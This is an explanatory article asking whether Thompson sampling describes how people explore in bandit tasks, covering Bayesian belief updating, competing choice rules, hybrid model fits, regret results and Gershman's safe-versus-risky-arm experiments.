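# Does Thompson sampling explain how people explore? Evidence from bandit tasks

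## Bandit tasks and the rules for exploring them

Someone deciding where to eat can go back to a favourite restaurant or try a new one. The favourite is the safer choice, but trying the new place gives the diner information, and if she likes it she can go back for years. Psychologists and computer scientists call going back to the favourite exploitation and trying the new place exploration, and they call the conflict between the two the explore-exploit dilemma. Thompson sampling is one rule for handling it. The chooser makes a random guess at how good each option is, based on what she already knows, and takes the option with the highest guess. Since about 2015, psychologists have asked whether people explore this way.

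Most of the evidence comes from bandit tasks, experiments in which a person chooses repeatedly between options ("arms") and must learn their average rewards by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, each of which pays out at random with odds the gambler doesn't know. The gambler sees only what the chosen lever pays. Similarly, the commuter in Speekenbrink Lab's *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part I)* (2019) takes the tube to work and never finds out how long cycling would have taken that day.

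A learner who only exploits can get stuck on a worse arm. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms that paid out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with a program that always picked the arm with the highest estimated payout rate. The program assumed a rate of 50% for arms it had not tried. If the 70% arm happens to pay on its first two tries, its estimate rises above 50% and then settles near 70%, so the program stays with it. In ten thousand simulated runs of a thousand choices each, the program sometimes ended up on a worse arm than the 90% one. A learner who explores all the time also does badly, because she never uses what she has found out.

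Finding the best balance is hard because each choice affects all the later ones. The learner would have to consider every arm, every payout it might give, and what she should then believe and choose, through to the last trial. With two arms that either pay or don't, each trial has four possible outcomes, so ten trials allow more than a million sequences. Many of those sequences give the same counts of wins and losses, which keeps a small problem like this manageable, but adding arms soon makes it unmanageable. Some problems are easier because of the Gittins index, a score that the statistician John Gittins showed how to compute for each arm separately. Always taking the arm with the highest index is optimal when the arms are independent, unplayed arms don't change, and future rewards lose value at a constant rate. Gershman and Niv (2015), in *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human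 Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the index can be read as the arm's predicted reward plus an "exploration bonus" for uncertainty. The method fails for restless bandits, in which average rewards drift over time. Except in special cases like those the index covers, people and programs have to rely on shortcuts.

Bandit tasks also leave out much of everyday exploration. Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, give the example of a wildlife photographer who climbs down a tree to reach another part of the forest, expecting no good pictures on the way down. In a standard bandit task, no choice leads anywhere new, because the same arms are there on the next trial. But this simplicity lets an experimenter work out exactly what a perfect learner would believe after every trial.

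### What an ideal learner believes

The posterior is the learner's belief about an arm's average reward after the outcomes seen so far. When payouts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the learner's starting belief is also Gaussian, the posterior stays Gaussian, and two numbers describe it completely. Its mean, Q, is the best estimate of the arm's average reward, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how uncertain that estimate is.

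The learner updates both numbers after each payout with a method called the Kalman filter, which engineers first developed for problems like tracking a moving target from noisy measurements. Call the payout r and the variance of the payouts around their average τ². The update has three steps:

- Learning rate: α = σ² / (σ² + τ²)
- New mean: Q + α(r − Q)
- New variance: (1 − α)σ²

After each choice, the learner's estimate of the chosen arm's mean payout moves a fraction α of the way towards the payout received. The fraction is large when the learner knows little about the arm and small when payouts are noisy.

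Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, gave 31 people a bandit task. They drew each arm's average from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100, and the payouts of a noisy arm varied around that average with variance 16. An ideal learner therefore starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for each arm. If the first payout from a noisy arm is 10 points, the mean rises to about 8.6, because the learning rate is 100/116, or about 0.86, and the variance falls from 100 to about 13.8. If the second payout from that arm is 4, the mean falls only to 6.5, because the learning rate is now 0.46, and the variance falls to 7.4. The variance depends only on how many times the learner has tried the arm, not on the size of the payouts.

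This uncertainty is different from the spread of the payouts. The posterior standard deviation shrinks as the gambler plays, even if the payouts keep varying as much as before. After a thousand plays of a slot machine with wildly different payouts, the gambler will still know its average very well.

In a restless bandit, an arm's average may change between trials, so on every trial the learner adds the variance of the drift to the variance of her estimate for each arm, including the arms she didn't choose. The drift in the restless task that Speekenbrink Lab describes has a variance of 16 per trial. An arm with a variance of 13.8 that goes unchosen for three trials would then have a variance of 61.8, and her next payout from it would change her estimate a lot. Drift also makes it risky to stop exploring. In one simulated run of this task, with four arms and 200 trials, the arm that was best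 for the first half later fell behind two others.

Gershman and Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, call the Kalman filter an idealization of human learning, and they use it because it has accounted well for choices in several bandit tasks. Researchers don't assume that people do this arithmetic in their heads. The filter describes what a person believes about each arm but not how they choose between arms, so two people with identical beliefs may still choose differently.

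### Four rules for choosing

A choice rule turns beliefs into choices. Four rules are common in the research on people, and an example from Russo and colleagues helps compare them. Three arms each pay either 1 or 0. The learner has tried arm A 1,000 times and won 600 times, arm B 1,000 times and won 400 times, and arm C only five times and won twice. (With these payouts the posterior is not Gaussian, but it still has a mean and a standard deviation.) Arm A has the highest estimate, and arm B is almost certainly worse than A. Arm C's estimate is about the same as B's but much less certain, so C could easily be the best of the three.

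Epsilon-greedy is the crudest of the four. The learner usually takes the arm with the highest estimate, and on a small fixed fraction of trials, ε, she picks one of the other arms at random:

P(arm with highest Q) = 1 − ε

When she explores, she chooses B as often as C, although only C is worth exploring. This waste grows with the number of arms.

Under softmax, better arms get chosen more often, in a graded way:

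P(choose k) = exp(γQ(k)) / Σⱼ exp(γQ(j))

The sum runs over all the arms, and γ sets how closely choices follow the estimates. With a large γ, the learner almost always takes the arm with the highest estimate, and with γ at zero she chooses all arms with equal probability. Softmax improves on epsilon-greedy because the learner rarely tries an arm with a very low estimate. But the formula doesn't include σ, so arms B and C, which have similar estimates, get similar shares of the choices even though the learner has tried B a thousand times and C five.

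The third rule, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), brings σ in as a bonus:

choose the arm with the highest Q(k) + βσ(k)

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule is named for the top end of a confidence interval. With β at 1.96, the learner ranks the arms by the upper limit of a 95% interval around each average, so she is in effect optimistic about whatever she knows least. The estimated average still affects her choice. Speekenbrink Lab gives the example of one arm with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1,000, and another with an estimate of 1,000 and a variance of 1. The first arm is far more uncertain, but its average almost certainly lies between −123 and 123, so learning more about it would be useless, and with any ordinary β the learner takes the second. UCB involves no randomness, so two learners with the same beliefs and the same β always make the same choice, except when there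 is a tie.

Thompson sampling uses σ in another way. The learner draws one random value from each arm's posterior and takes the arm with the highest draw:

draw Q̃(k) from a Gaussian with mean Q(k) and variance σ²(k), then choose the arm with the highest Q̃(k)

Draws for an arm the learner knows well land close to her estimate, while draws for an arm she hardly knows scatter widely and occasionally beat the draws for every other arm. Each draw is a plausible value for the arm's average, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading it as a guess at the next payout. Under this rule, the probability that the learner chooses an arm equals the probability she assigns to its being the best. For two arms, this gives a simple formula for the choice probabilities. In the example, the probabilities are 82% for A, practically zero for B and 18% for C. Pure Thompson sampling has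 no parameter like ε, γ or β to adjust.

The table gives the chance of choosing each arm on the next trial. The Thompson sampling figures come from Russo and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the formulas with the settings shown.

| Rule | Arm A (600 wins in 1,000) | Arm B (400 wins in 1,000) | Arm C (2 wins in 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
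| Softmax, γ = 10 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| UCB, β = 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 0% | 18% |

The UCB row depends heavily on β. With a bonus of one standard deviation instead of two, arm A scores slightly higher than arm C, and the learner picks A with probability 1.

Thompson sampling is by far the oldest of these ideas that can be dated. William R. Thompson of Yale proposed it in 1933, in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, as a way to divide patients between two treatments. Patients would receive each treatment in proportion to the probability, given the evidence so far, that it was the better one. Researchers largely ignored the proposal for decades, though a few rediscovered it independently, until its strong performance in practical tests made it popular with technology companies in the 2010s.

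Thompson also built a device to make the random draws. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes how he folded the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle and filled it with ball bearings, some dulled in copper sulphate. The numbers of shiny and dull balls depended on how often he had used each treatment so far. He shuffled the balls, let them line up along the long side, and read the next treatment off their order, which saved him a great deal of calculation. In four simulated trials of 40 patients, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The box assigned the treatment that always failed to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, compared with 20 under an even split.

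### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists divide these rules into directed and random exploration. In directed exploration, a person chooses an option because she knows less about it. In random exploration, her choices vary by chance, so she sometimes takes an option that looks worse without aiming at it in particular. *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization* (Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that many organisms do both. UCB is the standard model of directed exploration. Someone following it who is choosing between two restaurants that seem equally good goes to the newer one, and may keep going there until she is sure that it is no better than the old one. Thompson sampling is the usual model of random exploration. Someone following it who has just moved to a new neighbourhood eats at many different restaurants at first, because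 her guesses about each one vary so much, and settles into a routine as she learns.

Thompson sampling closely matches random exploration only when there are two arms. With two, the learner is always more likely to choose the arm with the higher estimate, however uncertain the other one is. With three or more this can fail, as the modelling in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* shows. Suppose the learner is sure that two arms are worth almost exactly 10 each, and estimates a third at 9, with a standard deviation of 10. Her draw for the third arm exceeds 10 about 46% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each of the other two. She therefore chooses the arm with the lowest estimate most often, which looks very much like directed exploration.

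Researchers use "random exploration" in two senses. Gershman and Tzovaras reserve it for randomness that grows with total uncertainty, meaning how unsure the person is about both arms combined, as distinct from the constant randomness of softmax. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, call the constant kind "undirected" exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, use "random exploration" for choice variability that increases with the number of choices a person still has to make.

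Randomness that scales with uncertainty can differ from randomness driven by the horizon, the number of choices remaining. A visitor who leaves town tomorrow and one staying for a month may know equally little about the local restaurants, but only the second has much to gain from trying them. Thompson sampling depends on the posterior alone, so it predicts equally variable choices from both visitors. If people choose more randomly when more choices remain, plain Thompson sampling cannot explain this unless their beliefs also differ.

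All four rules would make a person sometimes try the arm that looks worse, so we cannot tell which rule people follow just by seeing them explore. People may also combine rules, for example by adding a bonus for unfamiliar arms to some randomness.

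## What Thompson sampling predicts about choices

To tell the four rules apart in someone's choices, researchers need to know what each rule predicts. With two arms and Gaussian beliefs, a short calculation gives the probability of each choice under Thompson sampling, even though researchers can't see the learner's random draws, which differ on every trial.

### From two draws to one formula

The learner takes arm 1 if its draw is higher than arm 2's, so only the difference between the two draws matters, and we know its distribution:

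- The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is itself Gaussian.
- Its mean is Q(1) − Q(2), which is V.
- Its variance is σ²(1) + σ²(2), so its standard deviation is TU. The variances add even though we subtract the draws, because an unusually low draw for arm 2 raises the difference just as an unusually high draw for arm 1 does.

The learner picks arm 1 when this difference is above zero. A Gaussian quantity with mean V and standard deviation TU is above zero with probability

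P(choose arm 1) = Φ(V/TU)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below x. It equals 50% when x is 0, about 84% when x is 1 and about 98% when x is 2. Choice probabilities under Thompson sampling therefore depend on one ratio, the estimated difference between the arms divided by the uncertainty about that difference.

Suppose a learner chooses between two noisy arms like the one in the Kalman filter example, and its estimate for arm 1 is 2 points higher than for arm 2. Each arm has a prior variance (the variance of the starting belief) of 100 and a payout variance of 16, so after n tries of an arm, the learner's variance for that arm is 1/(1/100 + n/16).

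If the learner has tried each arm once and estimates that arm 1 is 2 points better, each variance is 13.8 and TU is √27.6, or 5.25. The ratio of the estimated difference to TU is 0.38, so she chooses arm 1 65% of the time. After ten tries of each arm, with the same estimated difference, each variance is 1.57, TU is 1.77 and the ratio is 1.13, so she chooses arm 1 87% of the time. For her to choose the arm with the higher estimate 90% of the time, the estimates would have to differ by 6.7 points after one try of each arm, but only 2.3 points after ten.

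### Slope and intercept

Plotted against V, these probabilities form an S-shaped choice function that passes through 50% at V = 0, whatever the total uncertainty. The curve flattens as total uncertainty grows. Near V = 0, each extra point of V adds about 22 percentage points to the probability of choosing arm 1 when TU is 1.77, but only about 8 when TU is 5.25.

UCB predicts something else. The learner takes arm 1 whenever V + βRU is above zero, so her choice function jumps from 0% to 100% at V = −βRU. Nobody's choices are that clean, so researchers who fit UCB to people add some noise. The version in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* adds random noise to each arm's score, and the size of this noise doesn't depend on uncertainty. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between the two scores, then

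P(choose arm 1) = Φ((V + βRU)/s)

The slope now depends only on s, and relative uncertainty shifts the curve sideways. At V = 0, the learner is more likely to choose the arm she knows less about.

The table compares the two rules, with the same prior variance and payout variance as before. The settings for UCB are only for illustration.

| Tries of arm 1 | Tries of arm 2 | V | Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 | Noisy UCB (β = 1, s = 4) chooses arm 1 |
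| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 65% | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 87% | 69% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 45% |

The first two rows differ only in total uncertainty, which changes the predicted choices only under Thompson sampling. In the middle two rows the estimates are equal, but the learner has tried one arm ten times and the other once. She picks each arm half the time under Thompson sampling and favours the arm she has tried once under UCB. In the last row the UCB learner prefers arm 2 although its estimate is 2 points lower. A Thompson sampler with Gaussian beliefs about both arms picks the arm with the lower estimate less than half the time.

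A change in the slope of the choice curve with total uncertainty suggests Thompson sampling, and a shift of the intercept towards the less familiar arm suggests an uncertainty bonus. Softmax predicts neither pattern. Under Thompson sampling, the choice probability Φ(V/TU) does not depend on the number of choices left.

### The hybrid model

A person could show both patterns at once. To allow for this, Gershman and Tzovaras and Tomov and colleagues fit a formula with a separate weight for each part:

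P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

We can rewrite the part in brackets as w₂RU + (w₁ + w₃/TU)V. The intercept, w₂RU, depends on relative uncertainty, and the slope, w₁ + w₃/TU, depends on total uncertainty. Fan and colleagues call the V term undirected exploration, the RU term directed exploration and the V/TU term random exploration.

Setting some weights to zero gives simpler rules. If only w₁ is nonzero, the formula becomes Φ(w₁V), which for two arms is almost the same curve as softmax. If only w₃ is zero, it becomes noisy UCB, where w₁ is 1/s and w₂ is β/s. A negative w₂ would mean that the person avoids the arm she knows less about. Researchers can therefore use the fitted weights to tell whether a person likes uncertainty, dislikes it or doesn't respond to it.

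Tomov and colleagues estimated average weights of 0.166 for V, 0.175 for RU and 0.005 for V/TU, all clearly above zero. The first two weights mean that, when the arms are noisy, one extra point of posterior standard deviation attracted people about as much as one extra point of estimated reward. The weight on V/TU is harder to interpret, and its small size matters later in this section.

Tomov and colleagues describe the formula as the exact form of the simplest mixture of UCB and Thompson sampling. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* makes a point that sits awkwardly with this: no pair of separate values, one for each arm, would produce these choice probabilities. To see the problem, imagine a learner who adds a bonus to each estimate and then draws a random value around the total. Her choices would follow

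P(choose arm 1) = Φ((V + βRU)/TU)

Here total uncertainty divides both the bonus and the value difference, so the intercept shrinks when both arms are unfamiliar. In the hybrid formula, the intercept depends only on RU. The two formulas may be hard to tell apart in data, but only the one that divides the bonus by total uncertainty comes from a learner who draws one value per arm. The hybrid model is best read as a convenient summary of how choices change with V, RU and TU. Its weights measure these effects well, but they don't show that people run two separate strategies and add up the results.

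### Three things that papers call Thompson sampling

The name "Thompson sampling" covers at least three formulas in this research, and they can give very different results on the same data.

The strict rule is Φ(V/TU), with w₃ equal to 1 and the other weights at zero. It has no weights left to adjust, so data can easily contradict its predictions. If a learner has tried each arm ten times and the estimates differ by 2 points, the rule predicts that she will choose the better-looking arm 87% of the time. The rule does need a prior variance and a payout variance, which researchers usually take from the experiment's design. A participant who thinks the payouts are noisier than they are could follow the rule perfectly and still seem to break it.

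The looser version puts a free weight on the ratio, giving Φ(w₃V/TU). *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* multiplies the standard deviation of each draw by a factor γ, so w₃ is 1/γ. If γ is 1, this is the strict rule. If γ is close to zero, the learner almost always takes the arm with the higher estimate, and if it is very large, she chooses almost at random. A weight above 1 can be interpreted as averaging several draws for each arm. For example, someone who averages four draws behaves as if w₃ were 2, because averaging four draws halves their spread.

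The version with the most freedom also includes V on its own:

P(choose arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₃V/TU)

Gershman and Tzovaras give this formula for Thompson sampling, and Tomov and colleagues describe the hybrid model as "pure Thompson sampling" when w₂ is zero, which leaves V in. Under this formula, the slope never falls below w₁ however uncertain the learner is, whereas under the strict rule it falls towards zero as uncertainty grows. This version could therefore fit a person whose choices barely responded to uncertainty, almost entirely through the V term, which doesn't depend on uncertainty.

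Gershman and Tzovaras scored four formulas on the choices of 116 people. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra weights, so lower scores are better.

| Terms in the formula | Score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| V | 13,493 |
| V/TU | 17,262 |
| V and RU | 12,874 |
| V, RU and V/TU | 12,689 |

The version of Thompson sampling that uses only V/TU, with a free weight, fits far worse than V alone, which ignores uncertainty. Yet adding V/TU to V and RU improves the fit. Tomov and colleagues report that Thompson sampling fits better than softmax, which is consistent with these results because their Thompson sampling model includes V as a separate term.

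The task probably explains part of the poor fit. Some of Gershman and Tzovaras's arms were "safe", meaning that they paid the same amount every time. The ideal learner knows a safe arm's value after one try, and Gershman and Tzovaras set its payout variance to 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. Once the learner has tried two safe arms, TU is about 0.0045, so a 2-point difference between them gives a ratio of about 450. The same difference between two noisy arms, each tried once, gives a ratio of 0.38. No single weight suits both cases. With w₃ at 1, the formula predicts that people never choose the worse safe arm, so a single accidental choice of that arm counts heavily against the formula. With w₃ at 0.005, it allows for such slips but predicts roughly 50/50 choices between noisy arms.

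This also affects how we should read Tomov and colleagues' weight of 0.005. For two noisy arms with estimates 2 points apart, the hybrid formula with the average weights predicts that people choose the better-looking arm 63% of the time, whether they have tried each arm once or ten times. The strict rule predicts 65% after one try of each and 87% after ten. A weight on V/TU can be reliably above zero while total uncertainty makes almost no difference to choices between noisy arms, because the term mostly affects choices where one or both arms are safe. So a paper that reports "evidence for Thompson sampling" from a positive w₃ has shown that choices become less consistent as total uncertainty rises, but not that they follow the strict rule. Even a model that matches people's choices doesn't establish whether they drew samples at all.

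### Matching beliefs, and what changes with more arms

Φ(V/TU) is also the probability that the learner gives to arm 1 being the better one, because she believes that the true difference between the two averages is Gaussian, with mean V and standard deviation TU. This match between her choice probabilities and her beliefs is called probability matching, and it holds because her draws come from the distributions that express those beliefs.

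Psychologists also use the term "probability matching" for an older finding. In guessing games, people who predict an event that happens 70% of the time tend to predict it on about 70% of trials, although predicting it every time would win more often. Thompson sampling differs because it matches choices to the chance that each arm is best, not to how often each arm pays out. Suppose two arms pay out 70% and 30% of the time. Someone who matches her choices to the payout rates keeps taking the better arm 70% of the time and wins on 58% of trials. As a Thompson sampler learns, the chance that the better arm is best approaches 100%, so she ends up winning on almost 70% of trials.

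Probability matching holds for any number of arms, but the split between slope and intercept holds only for two. With two arms, the learner compares one draw with another, and making one draw more variable adds noise to the comparison without favouring either arm. With three arms, a draw has to beat the higher of two others, which tends to be above both of their averages. A more variable draw does this more often.

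Suppose three arms have the same estimate, two with a standard deviation of 1 and the third with a standard deviation of 10. The learner chooses the uncertain arm about 48% of the time and each of the others about 26%. With nine well-known arms and one uncertain one, all with the same estimate, she chooses the uncertain arm about 44% of the time and each of the others about 6%.

Thompson sampling's response to uncertainty resembles directed exploration, but it isn't the same as adding a bonus. More uncertainty about an arm always makes it more attractive under UCB, whereas under Thompson sampling it makes a clear favourite less likely to be chosen. Suppose one arm has an estimate of 12 and two others have estimates of 10, all with a standard deviation of 1. A learner using Thompson sampling chooses the favourite about 87% of the time. If the favourite's standard deviation is 10 instead, she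 chooses it only about 56% of the time.

The shape of the beliefs matters too. Fox and colleagues note, in a two-arm example, that the arm with the lower mean may get more of the choices if its spread is larger. This can happen when beliefs are lopsided. It can't happen when both beliefs are Gaussian, because Φ(V/TU) is above 50% whenever V is above zero. Suppose a learner starts out thinking that every payout rate is equally likely, and an arm then pays out on all three of its tries. Her estimate for the arm is now 80%, but most of her belief lies above that. If another arm pays 82% of the time and she knows this almost exactly, she still chooses the first arm about 55% of the time.

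So tasks with more than two arms need a different calculation. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes a three-armed task, where the probability of choosing an arm is the chance that its draw beats both of the others. Calculating this requires a two-dimensional integral instead of a single value of Φ. The model also adds a bonus for arms the person has never seen and a small share of completely random choices, so its fit can't be credited to sampling alone. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), which re-estimates several models on Gershman and Tzovaras's data, applies a rule with V, RU and TU only to the two-armed task, while its softmax-based rules carry over to tasks with more arms.

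### How well the rule performs

One reason to expect people to use Thompson sampling is that it works well. Researchers measure performance by regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always picking the best arm. Any rule loses some reward while it learns, and how quickly these losses build up matters most in the long run.

Under very general conditions, the total regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of the number of trials, so the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) point out in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that no rule can guarantee a better growth rate across all problems. They contrast this with the Gittins index, which eventually leads a learner to settle on one arm for good, possibly the wrong one. If it is, her regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. A Thompson sampler with Gaussian beliefs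 never rules out an arm completely, because every arm always has some chance of the highest draw.

Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 without these guarantees, which came decades later. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), a thesis that mainly uses UCB, notes that the guarantees for Thompson sampling are still generally a little weaker than those for UCB, but that Thompson sampling often does better in practice and takes much less computation.

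It has been less clear why such a simple rule does so well, since the learner makes no attempt to plan ahead. Qu and colleagues answer this by showing that Thompson sampling for two arms is equivalent to solving a small optimisation problem on each trial. The learner behaves as if she chose her mix of arms to minimise

(M − x)² + νx

Here M is the value she expects the better arm to have, x is the reward she expects from her next choice, and ν is a penalty. Without the penalty, she would maximize x by taking the arm with the higher estimate. The penalty pulls her away from that choice, and its size depends on how unsure she is about which arm is better. For two Gaussian beliefs, the penalty is 2 × TU × φ(V/TU), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. As she learns, the penalty falls towards zero and she becomes greedy.

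In the earlier example, when the learner has tried each arm once and the estimates differ by 2 points, she expects to score 1.95 points less on the next trial than someone who knows which arm is better. If she took the arm with the higher estimate, she would expect to score 1.25 less, so the randomness in Thompson sampling lowers her expected score by 0.70 points. After ten tries of each arm, when she has less to learn, the expected loss from randomness is only 0.26.

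Qu and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling can be improved. They worked out a policy that takes into account how each choice affects later ones and minimises the sum of squared expected losses over an endless series of trials. In a simulation where the learner knew one arm's value exactly and had a standard Gaussian belief about the other, this policy had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling. Adding one step of planning to Thompson sampling closed much of the gap. Part of the reason is that both estimates are zero at the start of this simulation, so a Thompson sampler picks the known arm half the time and learns nothing from it. The unknown arm has the same expected reward and would teach her something, so a rule with an uncertainty bonus does better by choosing it.

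In some problems, random exploration brings no benefit. Singhvi, Zou and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits*, studied a setting where each round offers a few new options, each described by many random features, and the learner must learn how much each feature is worth. When the number of features is very large and the number of rounds grows with it, the learner learns almost equally fast whatever she picks. Always taking the option with the highest estimate is then nearly as good as any policy can be, and Thompson sampling loses up to twice as much. Singhvi and colleagues limit this conclusion to their model. In an ordinary bandit the arms stay the same, and a greedy learner can get stuck on a bad one. The result suggests that people would have less reason to explore at random in surroundings that change a lot on their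 own.

Long-run guarantees have little bearing on psychology experiments, where a game may last ten trials. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) splits the upper bound on Thompson sampling's regret into two parts. The first comes from initial exploration and is larger when the learner starts with vaguer beliefs. The second grows with the square root of the number of trials and hardly depends on those starting beliefs. In a short game, the first part may matter more.

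Simulations of short games are a better guide. Tomov and colleagues ran their fitted models on the same bandits their participants had played. The hybrid model earned more than UCB or Thompson sampling alone, and both earned more than softmax. Here "Thompson sampling" again includes the separate V term, so the simulation doesn't test the strict rule. Among the 31 participants, earnings correlated with the weights on V/TU (0.53) and RU (0.47). The V/TU correlation is weak evidence that scaling randomness to uncertainty raises earnings, because a larger weight on V/TU also makes choices more consistent overall, which would raise earnings by itself.

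## Experiments that vary how uncertain the options are

An uncertainty bonus shifts the choice function sideways, while Thompson sampling changes its slope. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by varying how uncertain the arms are and measuring how the choice function changes. Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, designed the main experiments of this kind after earlier studies had given mixed evidence about how people explore.

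### One noisy arm or two

In *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018), Gershman ran two bandit experiments. In one, people chose between a noisy arm, whose payouts varied around an average, and a fixed arm that always paid the same amount. In the other, both arms were noisy. He found that uncertainty affected both the intercept and the slope of the choice function, and that the hybrid model fit the choices best.

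These designs make it hard to tell which kind of uncertainty had which effect. One try reveals the value of a fixed arm, so its posterior standard deviation drops to zero. From then on, relative and total uncertainty are equal, because both are the standard deviation of the noisy arm. With the variances used so far (100 for the prior and 16 for the payouts), both are 3.7 after one try of the noisy arm and 1.8 after five. Since the two change together, the researcher can use only the shape of the effect to tell them apart.

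Two noisy arms better separate total uncertainty from relative uncertainty. If a person has tried each arm once, total uncertainty is high and relative uncertainty is zero. But participants choose how often to try each arm, and they return to arms that give high rewards. They learn most about the arm that looks better, so the more uncertain arm usually has the lower estimated value. A preference for uncertain arms is then hard to detect because the difference in value usually favors the other arm.

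### Safe arms and risky arms

Gershman's next task, which first appeared in *Uncertainty and Exploration* (published online in 2018), gave the experimenter more control. Each arm is labeled safe (S) or risky (R). A safe arm pays the same number of points on every trial of a game, while a risky arm's payoffs vary around an average that stays the same throughout the game. Each game pairs two new arms with randomly assigned labels. The averages of safe and risky arms come from the same distribution, and the instructions tell participants that they cannot judge how good an arm is from its label.

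This gives four conditions, which researchers name by the labels of arm 1 and arm 2. The table shows the ideal learner's uncertainty in each condition after it tries each arm once, and what two of the rules predict if the estimate for arm 1 is 2 points higher than the estimate for arm 2. Noisy UCB uses the same settings as before (β = 1, s = 4).

| Condition | RU | TU | Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 | Noisy UCB chooses arm 1 |
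| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RS | 3.7 | 3.7 | 70% | 92% |
| SR | −3.7 | 3.7 | 70% | 33% |
| RR | 0 | 5.3 | 65% | 69% |
| SS | 0 | 0.004 | 100% | 69% |

RS and SR have the same total uncertainty and opposite relative uncertainty, so a difference between their intercepts is evidence of a bonus. RR and SS differ in total uncertainty while relative uncertainty stays at zero, so a difference between their slopes is evidence of randomness that scales with uncertainty. The two kinds of uncertainty aren't perfectly separated, because participants still choose how often to try each arm, but the separation no longer depends on their choices alone.

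*Uncertainty and Exploration* found both effects, each in the comparison where it was expected. Gershman and Tzovaras then repeated the experiment with a different group. They emailed 867 members of openSNP, a database where people publish their consumer genetic test results, and 121 took part online. They excluded five who picked the better arm less than 55% of the time. The remaining 116 were 15 to 90 years old, with a median age of 41. Each played 30 games of 10 trials, and on average they picked the better arm 73% of the time.

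The intercepts for RS and SR differed in the direction of the risky arm (F = 40.46, p < 0.001), but the difference in slopes was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The slope was steeper for SS than for RR (F = 71.65, p < 0.001), and their intercepts did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). Tomov and colleagues had people do the same task in a brain scanner.

The difference in intercepts counts against Thompson sampling as a complete account, and the difference in slopes counts equally against softmax and noisy UCB. People in this task seem to combine at least two of these strategies.

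### What the model comparison adds

Gershman and Tzovaras's comparison of four formulas fits this picture, but RU improved the fit more than V/TU did. Adding RU to a formula with V alone improved the Bayesian information criterion by 619, and then adding V/TU improved it by another 185. Pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much better a model does than guessing, rose from 0.245 to 0.317 and then to 0.332. They added RU first, so some of its improvement may be shared with V/TU. They didn't include a formula with V and V/TU but not RU, although that is the version they call Thompson sampling.

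V/TU alone reached a pseudo-R² of only 0.075, probably because it predicts choices between safe arms with near-certainty. To fit a model, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. Suppose someone has tried two safe arms whose payouts differ by 2 points and then carelessly clicks on the worse one. Under the strict rule, this single click lowers the total by about 100,000. Random guessing on all of the roughly 35,000 choices in the experiment would lower it by about 24,000, so the fitted weight on V/TU has to be very small.

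The failure depends partly on the tiny payout variance that Gershman and Tzovaras gave safe arms, which is right for an ideal learner with a perfect memory. A person may remember only that one machine paid "about 12". If her memory of each safe payout has a standard deviation of 1 point, TU is 1.4, and Thompson sampling predicts that she picks the better of the two arms 92% of the time. Occasionally choosing the worse arm then lowers the rule's score very little. The score for V/TU alone is therefore strong evidence against sampling from the ideal learner's beliefs, but much weaker evidence against sampling from slightly imprecise ones. Defending the rule this way would require measuring the imprecision separately, because otherwise it is just another free parameter.

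### Poorer learning as a rival explanation

Gershman and Tzovaras point out that people might learn less well in RR games than in SS games, which could also flatten the slope. The horizontal axis of the choice function is V, which is calculated from the Kalman filter's estimates, not the participant's. When the participant's estimates differ from the filter's, her choices look random to the researcher even if she follows her own estimates closely.

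The effect can be large. Suppose a person moves her estimate of an arm halfway towards each new payout, however much she already knows about the arm. She chooses with constant noise, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and uses no bonus or sampling. After she has tried each arm five times, suppose the filter's estimate for arm 1 is 2 points higher than for arm 2. She then chooses arm 1 in 83% of cases if both arms are safe, and in 75% if both are risky. Her estimates of safe arms are almost exactly right because their payouts never vary, but her estimates of risky arms depend heavily on the last payout or two and sometimes put arm 2 ahead.

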